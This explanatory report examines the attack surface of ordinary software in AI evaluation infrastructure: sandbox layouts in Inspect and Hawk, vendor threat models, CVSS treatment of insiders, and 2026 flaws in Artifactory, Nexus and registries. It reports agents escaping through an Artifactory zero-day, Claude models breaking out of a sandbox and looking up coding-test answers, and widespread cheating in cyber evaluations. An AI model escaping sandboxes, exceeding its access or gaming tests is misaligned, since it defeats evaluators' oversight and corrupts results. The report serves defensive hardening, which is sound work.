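# The attack surface of ordinary software in AI evaluation infrastructure

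## What surrounds an AI model under test

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations now involve agents, which are AI models that act in steps through tools such as a command line. A researcher sets a task, and the model runs programs, reads their output and tries again until it finishes or runs out of time. Testing an agent requires computers for it to work on, a supply of software for those computers, a connection to the model, a way to score the result and a place to keep the records. Together, these machines and services make up the evaluation infrastructure.

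Most of that infrastructure is ordinary software. Evaluators start their test machines with Docker and Kubernetes, and fetch packages through the same repository servers that companies install for their own programmers. Developers designed most of these tools to keep outside attackers away from trusted users. But an agent under test already runs code inside the infrastructure with the evaluator's permission, and nobody can be sure in advance what it will try. Public evidence about how well the tools withstand such an insider comes from their makers' statements of what they defend against, published flaws, the speed of exploitation and repair, controlled experiments, and incident reports.

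### Why a sandbox still needs outside services

An agent's commands come straight from the model, usually without human review, so evaluators run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's code can touch. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, published *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* in August 2025. It named accidental damage to infrastructure as the primary concern, a ranking that predates the incidents of 2026. At the time, the institute was also running more tests in which agents deliberately try to escape, and was researching defences against misaligned models, which have goals their developers did not intend and might attack their sandboxes unprompted.

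Some tests run in a sandbox with no connections, which is the easiest kind to secure. But an agent that cannot install libraries would fail many tasks for reasons unrelated to skill, as a human programmer would. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists installing packages and executing code among the basic needs of coding agents, and AWS Labs adds calls to model providers and developer tools. The sandbox usually starts from an image, a packaged file system with the programs the task requires, and a container registry stores these images. The model normally runs elsewhere, on its developer's servers or on a separate cluster of graphics processors, so a program has to carry messages between the model and the sandbox.

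In June 2026, UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* sorted this infrastructure into five layers. "Evaluate" is the testing framework and "Isolate" is the sandboxing. "Connect" sits between researchers and model providers, where an organisation can audit calls and control costs. "Run" is the platform researchers work on, including its data and computing power, and "Scale" covers hosting the largest open-weight models. UK AISI says that teams tend to build this infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it. Public knowledge of real layouts therefore comes from UK AISI, the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and, since August 2026, OpenAI.

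### Inspect, a harness outside the sandbox

The harness is the program that passes the model its task, carries out its tool calls and records the result. UK AISI's harness, Inspect, has been open-source since May 2024. METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have adopted Inspect's sandboxing plugins.

Inspect's main process runs outside the sandbox. When the model asks to run a command, the main process passes the command to the sandbox, collects the output and returns it to the model. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for this part of Inspect, only the work that a tool requests through the sandbox interface runs in the container. The tool's own code runs in the main process. The sandbox therefore needs no connection to the model and no API key for it.

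METR built its evaluation platform, Hawk, on top of Inspect. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* treats the runner, the process that executes Inspect, as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted. The runner calls the model through a proxy with a short-lived token, while the sandbox holds neither a model key nor the proxy's address. In the layout that NVIDIA documents, by contrast, agents can run inside the sandbox, which then needs a network route to the model server.

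Keeping the harness outside the sandbox does not remove every risk. Docker's network rules apply to the container but not to the evaluation process, so a custom tool may reach the internet even when the sandbox cannot, and a web-search tool works regardless. UK AISI also foresees that sandboxed agents might one day reach Inspect's own code through injection attacks, in which crafted input makes a program do something its author did not intend.

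UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes:

- Tooling: which tools the model has, and whether it can execute code at all.
- Host: how well the sandbox keeps the model from escaping to the machine underneath or compromising it.
- Network: which other systems the model can reach, the internet included.

A sandbox can guard against some risks much better than others. For example, a virtual machine with unrestricted internet access protects its host but does little to protect anyone else's computers.

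The toolkit's three options differ mostly on the host axis. Docker Compose, the easiest to begin with, starts one or more containers together. The Kubernetes plugin serves larger and more complex environments, and UK AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* describes it as a way to run agent evaluations securely at scale. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, and METR's *Isolation Levels* warns that code which takes over a kernel controls everything running on it. The Proxmox plugin starts virtual machines, each with its own kernel, and UK AISI intends it for high-risk evaluations. An intermediate choice is to run containers on gVisor, a program that stands in for the host's kernel, as Hawk can do. None of Hawk's hardened options can pass a graphics processor through to the sandbox, so a task that needs one runs in an ordinary container.

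Network access depends largely on defaults. If the evaluator supplies no Docker Compose configuration, Inspect generates one that cuts off the network. A custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker Compose then allows outbound internet access unless the evaluator disables it.

### One task from start to score

Suppose a model must fix a bug in a Python program, and hidden tests decide whether the fix works. METR's *Architecture* shows which services such a run involves. A researcher submits a configuration file to Hawk's server, which uses Kubernetes to start a runner with Inspect inside.

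The runner first requests a container. According to UK AISI's *Extensions*, Inspect prepares the images once, then creates a fresh sandbox for each sample (one test item) and removes it afterwards. The agent normally controls nothing in this request because it has not started yet. However, UK AISI warns that an earlier agent with write access to a host directory could rewrite the configuration file and give later samples more privileges than the evaluator intended. Inspect therefore blocks writable host directories by default.

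Kubernetes, the orchestration tool, then places the container on one of the cluster's machines, which other sandboxes may share. The placement follows the evaluator's configuration, but once the container is running, that machine's kernel constantly receives agent-controlled input, because every program the agent starts in an ordinary container makes requests to the kernel.

The registry supplies the image. Its input also comes from the evaluator, usually as a name and a tag such as a version number. The same tag may point to a different image next month, and UK AISI explains how to pin an image by its digest, a fingerprint of its exact content. The agent has no part in this exchange as long as it cannot reach the registry, but it may be able to reach it when the same product also supplies packages to agents. OpenAI's internal installation of Artifactory, a repository server from JFrog, did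 both jobs, supplying packages and caching container images, so agents could send requests to the server that stored the images.

The agent now reads the source code, runs the program and looks at the error. Each command's output goes back to the runner, so the harness receives input that the agent controls. The output then goes to the model proxy as part of the next message. Inspect limits output to 10 megabytes per command and file reads to 100 megabytes each. Its built-in sandboxes cut off the beginning of an overlong output without reporting an error, so the evaluator has to notice when output is incomplete.

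When a program needs a library that the sandbox image lacks, the agent runs a package manager. In OpenAI's research environment, these requests went to internal mirrors. An artifact repository serving as a mirror stores packages and fetches missing ones from the public source. OpenAI used this setup to allow necessary installations with less direct contact with the outside, and to make the service more reliable. The repository receives the package name, the request address and any credentials directly from the agent. Unlike the sandbox, the repository also has a route to the internet, and in July 2026 agents under test at OpenAI got out through it.

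In Hawk, a sandbox cannot reach a package index unless the evaluation's configuration allows it. At Hawk's stricter level, a proxy normally allows only read requests, though METR notes that even these can carry data out in their URLs or headers.

When the agent stops, a scorer examines the result. Inspect's scorers run in the main process and use the sandbox interface to run tests or open files. Nearly everything they read comes from the agent's work, including the repaired program and the test output. METR advises evaluators to keep hidden tests in a separate container without a network. The runner can still reach that container because it sends commands through Kubernetes' control interface. File permissions also need care because, if the sandbox's default user is root (the administrator account), Inspect reads files with root's rights unless the evaluator names another user.

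Finally, Hawk's runner writes the logs to Amazon's storage service, using temporary credentials that cover only its own run. An importer parses each file and adds rows to a database, and researchers read the results in a web viewer. The storage, importer, database and viewer all handle text that the agent wrote, and they handle some of it after Inspect has deleted the sandbox.

### Basic security terms

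A system's attack surface is the set of points where an untrusted party can send it input or otherwise act on it. According to the documentation for the computing framework Ray, gVisor, for example, shrinks the host's attack surface because untrusted code interacts with gVisor's substitute kernel instead of the real one. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Command output crosses a trust boundary when it passes from the sandbox to the runner.

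Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a system than its owner granted. In July 2026, UK AISI reported an example from its own research platform, where an ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other users' workloads and data. A frontier model had found the chain for under £150 in usage fees, and the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Server-side request forgery is a flaw that lets a user make a server send network requests on the user's behalf. A repository server with this flaw could fetch a web page for a sandbox that has no internet access of its own.

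A CVE is the public identifier of a disclosed software vulnerability. For example, CVE-2026-66384 identifies a flaw in how Artifactory cached container images. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about when someone first exploits it. The Artifactory flaw was a zero-day in July 2026, when OpenAI reports that its agents exploited it, before it had an identifier. Installing every available update protects an evaluator against flaws that the makers have already fixed, but not against zero-days.

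### How an agent under test differs from an outside attacker

Companies usually plan for an outside attacker who has to find a way in and wants something once there. Gaining the ability to run code on the target's machines is a large part of that attacker's work. An evaluator gives the agent this ability at the start, because the test would be pointless without it. A vulnerability that only someone with an account and a command line can use may look minor to a company that trusts its staff, but it matters more in an evaluation because the agent already has both.

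The agent also has valid access to some services. OpenAI gave its agents shared credentials for the package repository so that they could install software. A login check therefore does not stop these agents, and because they share credentials, the login alone does not identify which agent sent a request.

Agents in a large evaluation can also make many more attempts than a single intruder. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes over one week of OpenAI's evaluations. Anyscale, a company that sells computing infrastructure, says it has started 100,000 sandboxes in 20 seconds. If an attack works only once in a thousand attempts, a single intruder will probably give up, but the agents in a large evaluation may make that many attempts in an afternoon. OpenAI says agents can also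 share discoveries and build on one another's progress.

The least familiar difference is the motive, since an agent may attack a system it has no interest in simply because the attack helps with its task. OpenAI describes the July intrusions as a byproduct of models trying to solve their evaluation tasks. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating does not always involve a break-in, so this finding does not measure how often models attack infrastructure. It does suggest that evaluators should take precautions even with models they do not suspect of hostile intent.

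An evaluator can monitor an AI model from its first command, which few companies can do with an intruder. In Inspect's design, every command starts from the harness, which can record it. For high-risk runs, METR recommends that a person review tool calls live and end any run that exceeds its scope. But the harness can record only the command and its output, not everything a program does while running, and no team of reviewers could follow 1,200 agents at once.

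## Whom the tools were designed to keep out

A threat model describes whom a system defends against, what that party can do, and what the system's makers assume is safe. The makers of Artifactory, Docker, Kubernetes, Jenkins, GitHub Actions and GitLab reveal much of their threat models in the security advice they give administrators. Most of that advice is undated, so version numbers are the best guide to its age.

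The tools' makers differ in how much they trust people who already have access. Artifactory's maker focuses on who can log in, and Docker's maker focuses on who can control its central program. The makers of CI systems, which build and test code automatically, treat anyone who can submit code as a possible attacker.

### Package repositories

An Artifactory administrator can turn on anonymous access, which lets people use the server without logging in. JFrog "does not recommend" this in its *Security Configuration*, which mentions releases up to 7.135. Visitors could reach current and future repositories and any sensitive data in them. An administrator who still wants anonymous access should create a separate permission that allows only reading, and only from selected repositories.

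JFrog has also tightened the defaults. Since version 7.66, adding the anonymous user to a new project has required editing a configuration file. Version 7.84.3 removed the anonymous user from two broad default permissions.

The July 2026 Artifactory flaws required anonymous access, but turning it off protects only against parties without an account. An evaluator who wants agents to install packages may well give them an account, as OpenAI did.

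Most of Artifactory's other access settings also protect the login, including multi-factor authentication, password expiry and temporary suspension after failed attempts. None of these hinders an agent that received valid credentials with its task. The lifetime of those credentials matters more. The suggested lifetime for a new access token, the string that a program presents instead of a password, is 365 days, although an evaluation may be over in an afternoon. Unless an administrator sets a maximum, project administrators can also create tokens that never expire.

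### Containers and clusters

Docker creates containers through a daemon, a background program that has root privileges on the host unless the administrator chooses rootless mode. In its guide to engine security, Docker says that "only trusted users" should control the daemon. The daemon can share any directory on the host with a container and let the container change anything in it, so whoever controls the daemon effectively controls the host.

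An agent under test should have no control over how containers are created. In Inspect's layout, the harness starts the containers and the agent only works inside them. Evaluators still need to heed Docker's warning that a program that creates containers on someone else's behalf must check the parameters it passes on. Otherwise, a malicious user could make it create containers with more access than the operator intended.

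Docker also points out that even if a firewall blocks other machines from the daemon's interface, containers on the same host may still be able to reach it. An administrator thinking only of outside attackers could easily believe the interface was closed. Docker therefore requires certificates for any connection to the daemon over HTTP, and the daemon won't start without them.

Kubernetes runs containers in groups of one or more, called pods, and many organisations put several tenants on one cluster of machines. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, written for version 1.35, which the project no longer actively maintains, describes two common arrangements. In one, several teams from the same organisation share a cluster, usually with some trust between them. In the other, a software vendor runs a separate copy of its product for each customer, and the customers have no access to the cluster itself.

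AI evaluations don't fit this division well. Researchers who share a cluster resemble the cooperating teams, but models write the code in their sandboxes, and the researchers' trust in each other is no reason to trust that code.

Kubernetes's defaults suit cooperating teams. All pods can communicate with one another, their traffic is unencrypted, and a pod can look up the names of services anywhere in the cluster. For stricter separation, the Kubernetes maintainers recommend a policy that denies traffic between pods and then allows whatever the work requires. But these policies have no effect if the cluster's network plugin does not support them, so an evaluator who writes one also has to check that it works.

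If each tenant has its own machines, an attacker who escapes from a container finds only that tenant's containers on the machine. However, the maintainers warn that a skilled attacker could still use the permissions of the machine's management program to reach workloads elsewhere in the cluster. For extreme cases, they suggest a separate cluster for each tenant, possibly on dedicated hardware.

### Build servers

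A CI system is built to run other people's code, and its developers trust those people less than they trust its administrators. *Controller Isolation*, by the developers of the widely used CI system Jenkins, lists three groups who are "less trusted than a Jenkins administrator" but influence what happens during a build: users who can configure jobs, people who write build scripts, and people who write the code under test. An agent that submits code for a build belongs to the last group, so Jenkins' developers have already planned for someone in its position.

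Their protection depends on where the build runs. By default, a new Jenkins installation runs builds on its controller, the central server that manages them. Any build there has the same access to the controller's files as Jenkins does. The Jenkins developers chose this default to make it easier to get started, but call it "inadvisable longer term". They advise administrators to move all builds to other machines, which are called agents in Jenkins but are not AI agents.

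In Jenkins, a build machine can request files from the controller or have it run certain commands. Jenkins filters these requests so that a hijacked build machine cannot take over the controller. Administrators could switch the filter off until version 2.326, which made it permanent.

GitHub's own runners are clean, temporary virtual machines, so code cannot compromise them permanently. Self-hosted runners, which customers supply, don't have this guarantee. GitHub says customers should "almost never" use them for public repositories, where any user can compromise the machine by proposing a change.

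GitHub urges caution with private repositories too, because people who can read one can generally copy it and propose a change. That access may be enough to compromise the runner and obtain its secrets. An agent that fixes bugs and submits its work for review has at least that much access.

Some GitHub customers destroy each self-hosted runner after a job. According to GitHub, this may be less effective than intended, because nothing guarantees that the runner handled only one job. GitHub offers a type of runner that accepts at most one job, but reusing the same hardware can still expose information.

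GitLab's *Security for self-managed runners* describes the company's pipelines as enabling a "remote code execution service". Security researchers normally use "remote code execution" for one of the most serious kinds of flaw, but CI systems are built to run users' code remotely. Any user with the ordinary Developer role could compromise the machine that hosts a runner, deliberately or by accident.

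The risk depends on the executor, the method GitLab's runner uses to start a job. The shell executor runs jobs directly on the host, and GitLab reserves it for trusted builds. Containers reduce the risk, but users who share a runner may still be able to access one another's material. Under one caching setting, for example, a job can start from a private image that another user has already downloaded, even if the user running the job has no permission to download it.

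GitLab suggests putting runners on a network segment separate from other infrastructure. Most jobs still need the internet to fetch packages, so GitLab's customers, like evaluators, face a conflict between isolating jobs and supplying what they need.

| Tool | Party the tool trusts | Limit its maker states | Does an agent under test break the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog Artifactory | Users with a login, within their permissions | Anonymous access may expose repositories and sensitive data | Yes, if the agent has credentials |
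| Docker | Anyone who controls the daemon | Default settings may leave isolation incomplete | Only if the agent can reach the daemon, but the limit on isolation applies regardless |
| Kubernetes | Administrators and, to a degree, other teams | Containers isolate less well than virtual machines | Yes, on a cluster set up for cooperating teams |
| Jenkins | Administrators | Builds on the controller can access its files | Yes under the default setup; much less if builds run elsewhere |
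| GitHub Actions with self-hosted runners | Anyone who can propose a change | Untrusted code can compromise the runner permanently | Yes, if its code runs there |
| GitLab with the shell executor | Anyone who can run a job | Suitable for trusted builds only | Yes, if its code runs there |

### How strong a boundary a container is

Much depends on whether a container can hold code that tries to escape. *SP 800-190 (DRAFT)*, the container security guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes containers as "a form of operating system virtualization", meaning that they share the host's kernel, unlike virtual machines.

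The Kubernetes maintainers conclude from the same distinction that containers offer "a weaker isolation boundary than virtual machines". For untrusted code, they recommend adding either a virtual machine or a substitute kernel such as gVisor. Google Cloud, which sells a managed version of Kubernetes, concedes that Kubernetes "cannot guarantee perfectly secure isolation between tenants". It suggests that customers consider keeping outside code off machines that process sensitive information.

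Other makers are more relaxed about security. GitLab says that Docker "can be considered safe" in non-privileged mode, where the container lacks full root powers on the host. Docker calls its containers "by default, quite secure", but warns that the defaults "may provide incomplete isolation", on their own or in combination with kernel vulnerabilities.

These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different workloads. An ordinary container is a reasonable barrier around an employee's build job, which may contain mistakes but is unlikely to attack the kernel. An agent that will try any route to finish its task needs a stronger barrier.

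The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted without authorisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency warned that agents could find misconfigurations or vulnerabilities in the controls around them and escape. It also advised separating the agent's execution from the supporting infrastructure and from the servers that run the model.

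Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants every agent in a sandbox and encourages several layers of isolation. The NCSC's scale for computing isolation ranges from an agent running beside other workloads with nothing between them to an agent on dedicated hardware. An ordinary container on a shared host falls well short of the top. The NCSC is still preparing the formal guidance that will replace this advice.

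A virtual machine improves on a container. But in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) agrees with a tester's finding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

### How severity scores discount insiders

Assumptions about who is already inside also affect how urgent a flaw looks. CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of a vulnerability, rates a flaw lower if an attacker needs prior access to use it. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains the formula, which in version 3.1 adds an impact value to an exploitability value.

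Consider a flaw with full impact, which lets an attacker read all the data, change all of it and shut the service down. Each of these three losses has a weight of 0.56, so:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.873

Suppose that the attack is simple, which has a weight of 0.77, and that no victim has to click on anything, which has a weight of 0.85. Then:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.77 × 0.85 × access weight × privilege weight

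The last two weights depend on the access the attacker needs to begin. Local access means being able to run programs or change files on the machine.

| What the attacker needs | Access weight | Privilege weight | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.887 | 9.8 |
| Network access and an ordinary account | 0.85 | 0.62 | 2.835 | 8.8 |
| Local access | 0.55 | 0.85 | 2.515 | 8.4 |
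| Local access and an ordinary account | 0.55 | 0.62 | 1.835 | 7.8 |

CVSS labels scores of 9.0 and above "critical" and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high". This flaw is rated "high" instead of "critical" because an attacker needs an account to exploit it, so an organisation that repairs critical flaws first would leave it until later.

A flaw may be rated less serious because an attacker would first need certain access to exploit it, but an agent in an evaluation may start with all of that access. The threat model in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to run code inside the container as "granted by design", and in most of the paper's tests the agent is also root there.

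How much of the score reduction disappears depends on the component. An agent with credentials for a package repository meets both conditions for the 8.8 flaw, so the flaw is as accessible to that agent as a 9.8 flaw is to a stranger. But the agent has no local access to the repository server, so the reduction for flaws that require local access still applies.

An agent's programs already run on the kernel underneath an ordinary container, so a kernel flaw rated 7.8 may be within reach unless the container's restrictions block the function involved. With gVisor or a virtual machine in between, the agent would have to get through another layer first. For an evaluator, a 7.8 flaw in a kernel that agents use can therefore be more urgent than a 9.8 flaw in a server the agents cannot contact.

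Some discounts are still justified. A flaw with the same impact scores 7.2 over the network if exploiting it requires an administrator's account, which an agent should not have.

CVSS also lets organisations recalculate a score for their own circumstances. An evaluator whose agents all have accounts can set the privilege requirement to "none", which turns the 8.8 into a 9.8. But someone has to do this for each flaw, because the published score normally describes the general case.

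### Deployment against the makers' advice

The makers can fairly reply that they have warned against many of these uses. An evaluator who runs agents in ordinary containers, on a cluster with open traffic between pods, has disregarded the Kubernetes maintainers' advice on untrusted code. Running an agent's code on Jenkins' controller or on a long-lived GitHub runner full of secrets also goes against the makers' advice. Anyscale has offered a similar defence in the dispute over Ray's missing authentication. Part of the risk therefore comes from how evaluators deploy the software, and they can reduce that part without waiting for a fix.

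This defence is weaker where a maker's defaults contradict its own advice. Jenkins' developers advise against running builds on the controller, but a new installation does so by default. Kubernetes' maintainers recommend blocking traffic between untrusted tenants, but the default settings allow it. Docker can map the root user inside a container to an unprivileged user on the host, which would limit the damage from an escape, but an administrator has to turn this on. These defaults make the tools easier to set up, but they leave a hurried team with the less secure configuration.

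Users may also miss the advice. In *Improve documentation on security implications of the runner*, an entry in its public issue tracker, GitLab acknowledged that some users and customers "may not be aware" of its security recommendations. It proposed stating in the installation instructions that a runner is a remote code execution environment.

An evaluator who follows every recommendation is still somewhat exposed, because the repository server may have an unknown flaw that agents could exploit with only read access.

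Evaluators have also had to revise their threat models. Defences against accidental damage, which was still UK AISI's main concern in August 2025, do not necessarily stop an attack. For example, Docker's control groups limit how much memory and processor time a container can use, which makes a runaway program less likely to bring down the host. According to Docker, they do not help prevent one container from accessing another's data.

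UK AISI advised evaluators to choose safeguards that suit the risks of each evaluation, and left that choice to the technical lead and the senior person responsible for the work.

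## Published flaws in artifact repositories and container registries

An agent in a well-built sandbox can contact very few machines, and the package repository is often one of them. Evaluators therefore have good reason to study the repository's published flaws, but the record is hard to interpret. JFrog published 20 security advisories for Artifactory between December 2021 and January 2026, then 43 in the 33 days from 27 July to 28 August 2026, nearly a hundred times the earlier rate.

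### Why caching exposes a repository

A caching repository accepts requests from the sandbox and can reach the internet, so an agent, or anyone else, who can influence which address it contacts gains some of its network access. Users always have a little influence because they choose the packages. A package's description may also list other download addresses, and the repository has to check which of them are legitimate.

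Deciding which outside addresses an artifact repository should accept is difficult. In July 2026, JFrog tightened Artifactory's checks on outside addresses for Terraform, a tool for setting up computing infrastructure. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* warns that Artifactory may now reject legitimate addresses, which an administrator then has to allow.

A repository also handles many package formats, and each needs its own code to unpack archives and read descriptions written by strangers. The July release that tightened the Terraform checks also added new kinds of repository, including one for packages in the Lua programming language.

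All users of an artifact repository share its stored copies. If an agent replaces a cached package, the next sandbox to request it may run the replacement. Container registries that cache images from elsewhere carry the same risk.

### The Artifactory record

A recount of JFrog's advisory table confirms the totals of 20 and 43. The figures for access are based on brief descriptions and involve some judgement.

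| | December 2021 to January 2026 | 27 July to 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | | |
| Critical | 3 | 1 |
| High | 4 | 17 |
| Medium | 11 | 23 |
| Low | 2 | 2 |
| **Access required** | | |
| No account | 2 | 8 |
| Ordinary account | 6 | 20 |
| Administrator, or another special permission or credential | 6 | 9 |
| Not stated | 6 | 6 |

Of the 43 recent flaws, 28 required no account or only an ordinary one, and only one required what JFrog calls a "highly privileged" user. An agent with credentials for installing packages may have the access needed to exploit those 28, although some also depend on how the administrator has set up the server.

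The type of flaw changed too. Six of the older 20 worked through a victim's web browser, for example by getting someone to open a crafted link, but none of the 43 did. An attacker could exploit most of the 43 by sending requests to the server, which an agent already does when it installs packages.

The dates in the table show when JFrog published each flaw, which may be well after JFrog learned of it. Four of the 13 advisories from 27 July describe flaws that JFrog had fixed in earlier releases, so some of the summer's increase comes from JFrog announcing older fixes.

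The table is also incomplete. JFrog's notes for the July release list several security fixes without CVE numbers, including one for a flaw that let low-privileged users read configuration data. Some of these fixes may match advisories published separately. On 26 October, JFrog released fixes for "several high severity security issues" but withheld the details to protect customers who had not yet upgraded.

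The CVE record for earlier years is also incomplete. JFrog's *Artifactory Fixed Security Vulnerabilities* describes three critical flaws in Artifactory's access controls that never received a CVE. One let an unauthorised user send requests that ran under someone else's identity.

### What the 2026 flaws put at risk

The 43 flaws fall into six classes according to what went wrong. Missing permission checks are the most common, and flaws in logins, tokens and privileges have the highest severity ratings.

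| Class | Flaws | Rated high or critical | Main risk in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side requests | 6 | 1 | Loss of network isolation |
| Missing or incorrect permission checks | 16 | 3 | Loss of separation between runs |
| Faulty logins, tokens and privileges | 12 | 10 | Loss of administrative control |
| Cache poisoning | 2 | 2 | Tampered packages |
| Unsafe handling of files and data | 6 | 2 | Tampering with the server or its files |
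| Keys stored in readable form | 1 | 0 | Exposure of encrypted connections |

Some of the six server-side request flaws let the user read the response as well as trigger the request. JFrog rated five of the six medium or low. In an ordinary company, where employees can already browse the internet, such a flaw mainly endangers internal services. But an evaluator may have installed the repository to keep agents off the internet, and the same flaw can defeat that purpose. The 20 older advisories include no flaws of this class.

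Most of the permission flaws let users see data they should not. Users without read access to a repository could view private information about packages in several formats, including those for .NET and PHP. Similar mistakes across formats suggest that developers have to get the same permission check right for each one.

One flaw exposed other repositories' build settings, which may contain passwords. Another let an ordinary user permanently delete protected records across repositories. If several evaluations share one server, an agent could use a flaw like the first to see material from another run.

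Artifactory's token flaws were more serious because they could turn an ordinary user into an administrator. In one case, Artifactory checked who had issued a token but not what the token allowed its holder to do. In another, it failed to verify a signature properly, so a non-administrator could obtain a valid administrator's token. An administrator can change other users' permissions, so these flaws also put the server's other protections at risk.

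CVE-2026-82329, the only flaw that JFrog rated critical that summer, also belongs to this class. Under Artifactory's default settings, it could give administrative control to someone with no account. Attackers reportedly began exploiting it within days of its disclosure (Kovacs, 2026, *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild*).

*JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that two Artifactory flaws let attackers poison package metadata across repositories. One flaw required no account, and the other required only a low-privileged one. Cache poisoning means getting a server to store false content that it later hands out as genuine. In an evaluation, this content could affect later tests and make their results unreliable, even if no agent had left its sandbox.

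The flaws in handling files and data arise when the repository unpacks and reads what others supply. The worst involved deserialization, in which a program rebuilds its internal objects from stored data. A low-privileged user could supply harmful data and possibly run code on part of the server. Most of the others were path traversal flaws, in which a crafted file path leads outside the intended folder.

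A severity rating can be a poor predictor of risk. OpenAI says its agents exploited CVE-2026-66384, a path traversal flaw that let a user write data outside the folder for cached container images. Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) lists a CVSS score of 5.3, or "medium", but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August.

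The low score has three causes. The flaw lets an attacker change data but not read it or shut down the service, it requires an account, and it works only under certain conditions. The last of these lowers the weight for complexity from 0.77 to 0.44:

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.620

The sum rounds up to 5.3. An evaluator whose agents all have accounts can remove the reduction for requiring an account, but the score rises only to 5.9, which is still "medium", so even a careful recalculation could have left this flaw far down the list of repairs. The score reaches 7.5, or "high", if the evaluator also knows that the server meets the special conditions.

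### The flaws credited to OpenAI

Artifactory 7.161.15, released on 27 July 2026, fixed nine flaws with CVEs. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight of them as credited to OpenAI staff. ToolsLib (2026) repeats that number from the news site BleepingComputer. The security company Rescana lists eight of the nine, omitting a permission flaw, CVE-2026-65922, which is therefore probably the one not credited to OpenAI staff.

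OpenAI's models found these flaws during a security evaluation, in which agents used Artifactory to get out to the internet. Rescana's eight consist of:

- three server-side request flaws
- two flaws that could give a user more privileges
- one case of unsafe deserialization
- one path traversal flaw
- one flaw that exposed the settings of software builds

JFrog rated four of the eight flaws high and four medium. It says the release's flaws could cause a critical attack "when chained together" if anonymous access is enabled. A CVSS score normally describes one flaw at a time, so an administrator who looked only for critical scores would have missed all eight.

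Anonymous access is off by default, but this protects an evaluator less than it protects an ordinary company. JFrog says that users with an account or limited permissions can exploit four of the eight flaws, and an agent may have both.

Some versions of Artifactory could give an internal token for the anonymous user to someone who had not logged in, even with anonymous access disabled (CVE-2026-42018). JFrog rated the flaw high severity.

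### Nexus, Distribution and Harbor

Sonatype's Nexus Repository, which does much the same work as Artifactory, has had a similar jump in published flaws. *Sonatype Nexus Repository Manager*, a page on the vulnerability-tracking site stack.watch, lists two flaws for 2025 and 42 for 2026 up to early November. Sonatype's *Security Advisories* lists another 11 dated 2 December, ten of them with CVEs.

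These figures are minimums. The site lists no Nexus flaws for 2024, but *CVE-2024-5764*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes one. Every Nexus version from 3.0.0 to 3.72.0 used an encryption passphrase written into its own code.

Artifactory and Nexus have similar numbers of published flaws, 43 and 42, but more of the Nexus flaws required special access to exploit. According to the conditions stack.watch lists, 26 of the Nexus flaws required an administrative permission or one that an administrator had specially delegated. An agent that only installs packages should have neither. Only nine of the Artifactory flaws required special access of any kind. These conditions are more useful than the totals to an evaluator choosing between the two products.

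Two of the remaining Nexus flaws let accounts with read-only access upload files to certain repositories, so an evaluator who gave agents only that access could still have been exposed to tampering. In a third, Nexus followed redirects (instructions from a server to fetch from another address) without checking where they led. A malicious or compromised package source could therefore send Nexus to an internal address, and a user with read access could receive the response.

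In July and August, JFrog disclosed server-side request flaws in Artifactory's handling of Terraform and of CocoaPods, a package format for Apple software. In December, Sonatype disclosed the same class of flaw in Nexus for the same two formats. Five of Sonatype's 11 December advisories concern proxy repositories, which fetch packages from elsewhere. The overlap between the two products suggests that fetching packages this way is hard to do safely. Researchers may also have read JFrog's advisories and then looked for the same problems in Nexus.

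At least one flaw is hard to separate from the product's function. A Nexus administrator can point a proxy repository at an internal address, including one that serves cloud credentials. Companies may have good reasons to fetch packages from internal servers, so blocking all internal addresses could break legitimate setups. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0600* (2026), version 3.88.0 introduced a setting that works around the problem, but Nexus "remains vulnerable by default".

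Two flaws from April 2026 in Distribution, an open-source container registry, also involve caching. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33540* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in how Distribution works as a cache for another, upstream registry. The upstream registry could specify where Distribution logs in, and Distribution could send its stored password to an attacker's server. Exploiting this requires a malicious or compromised upstream registry, which an agent in a sandbox would not normally control.

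The second flaw, described in GCVE's *CVE-2026-35172* (2026), could make deleted content available again because a cache still held a record of it. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in distribution* (2026), the flaw affects only servers that use a particular cache and allow deletion. An evaluator who deleted an image containing test answers, for example, might wrongly assume that nobody could download it.

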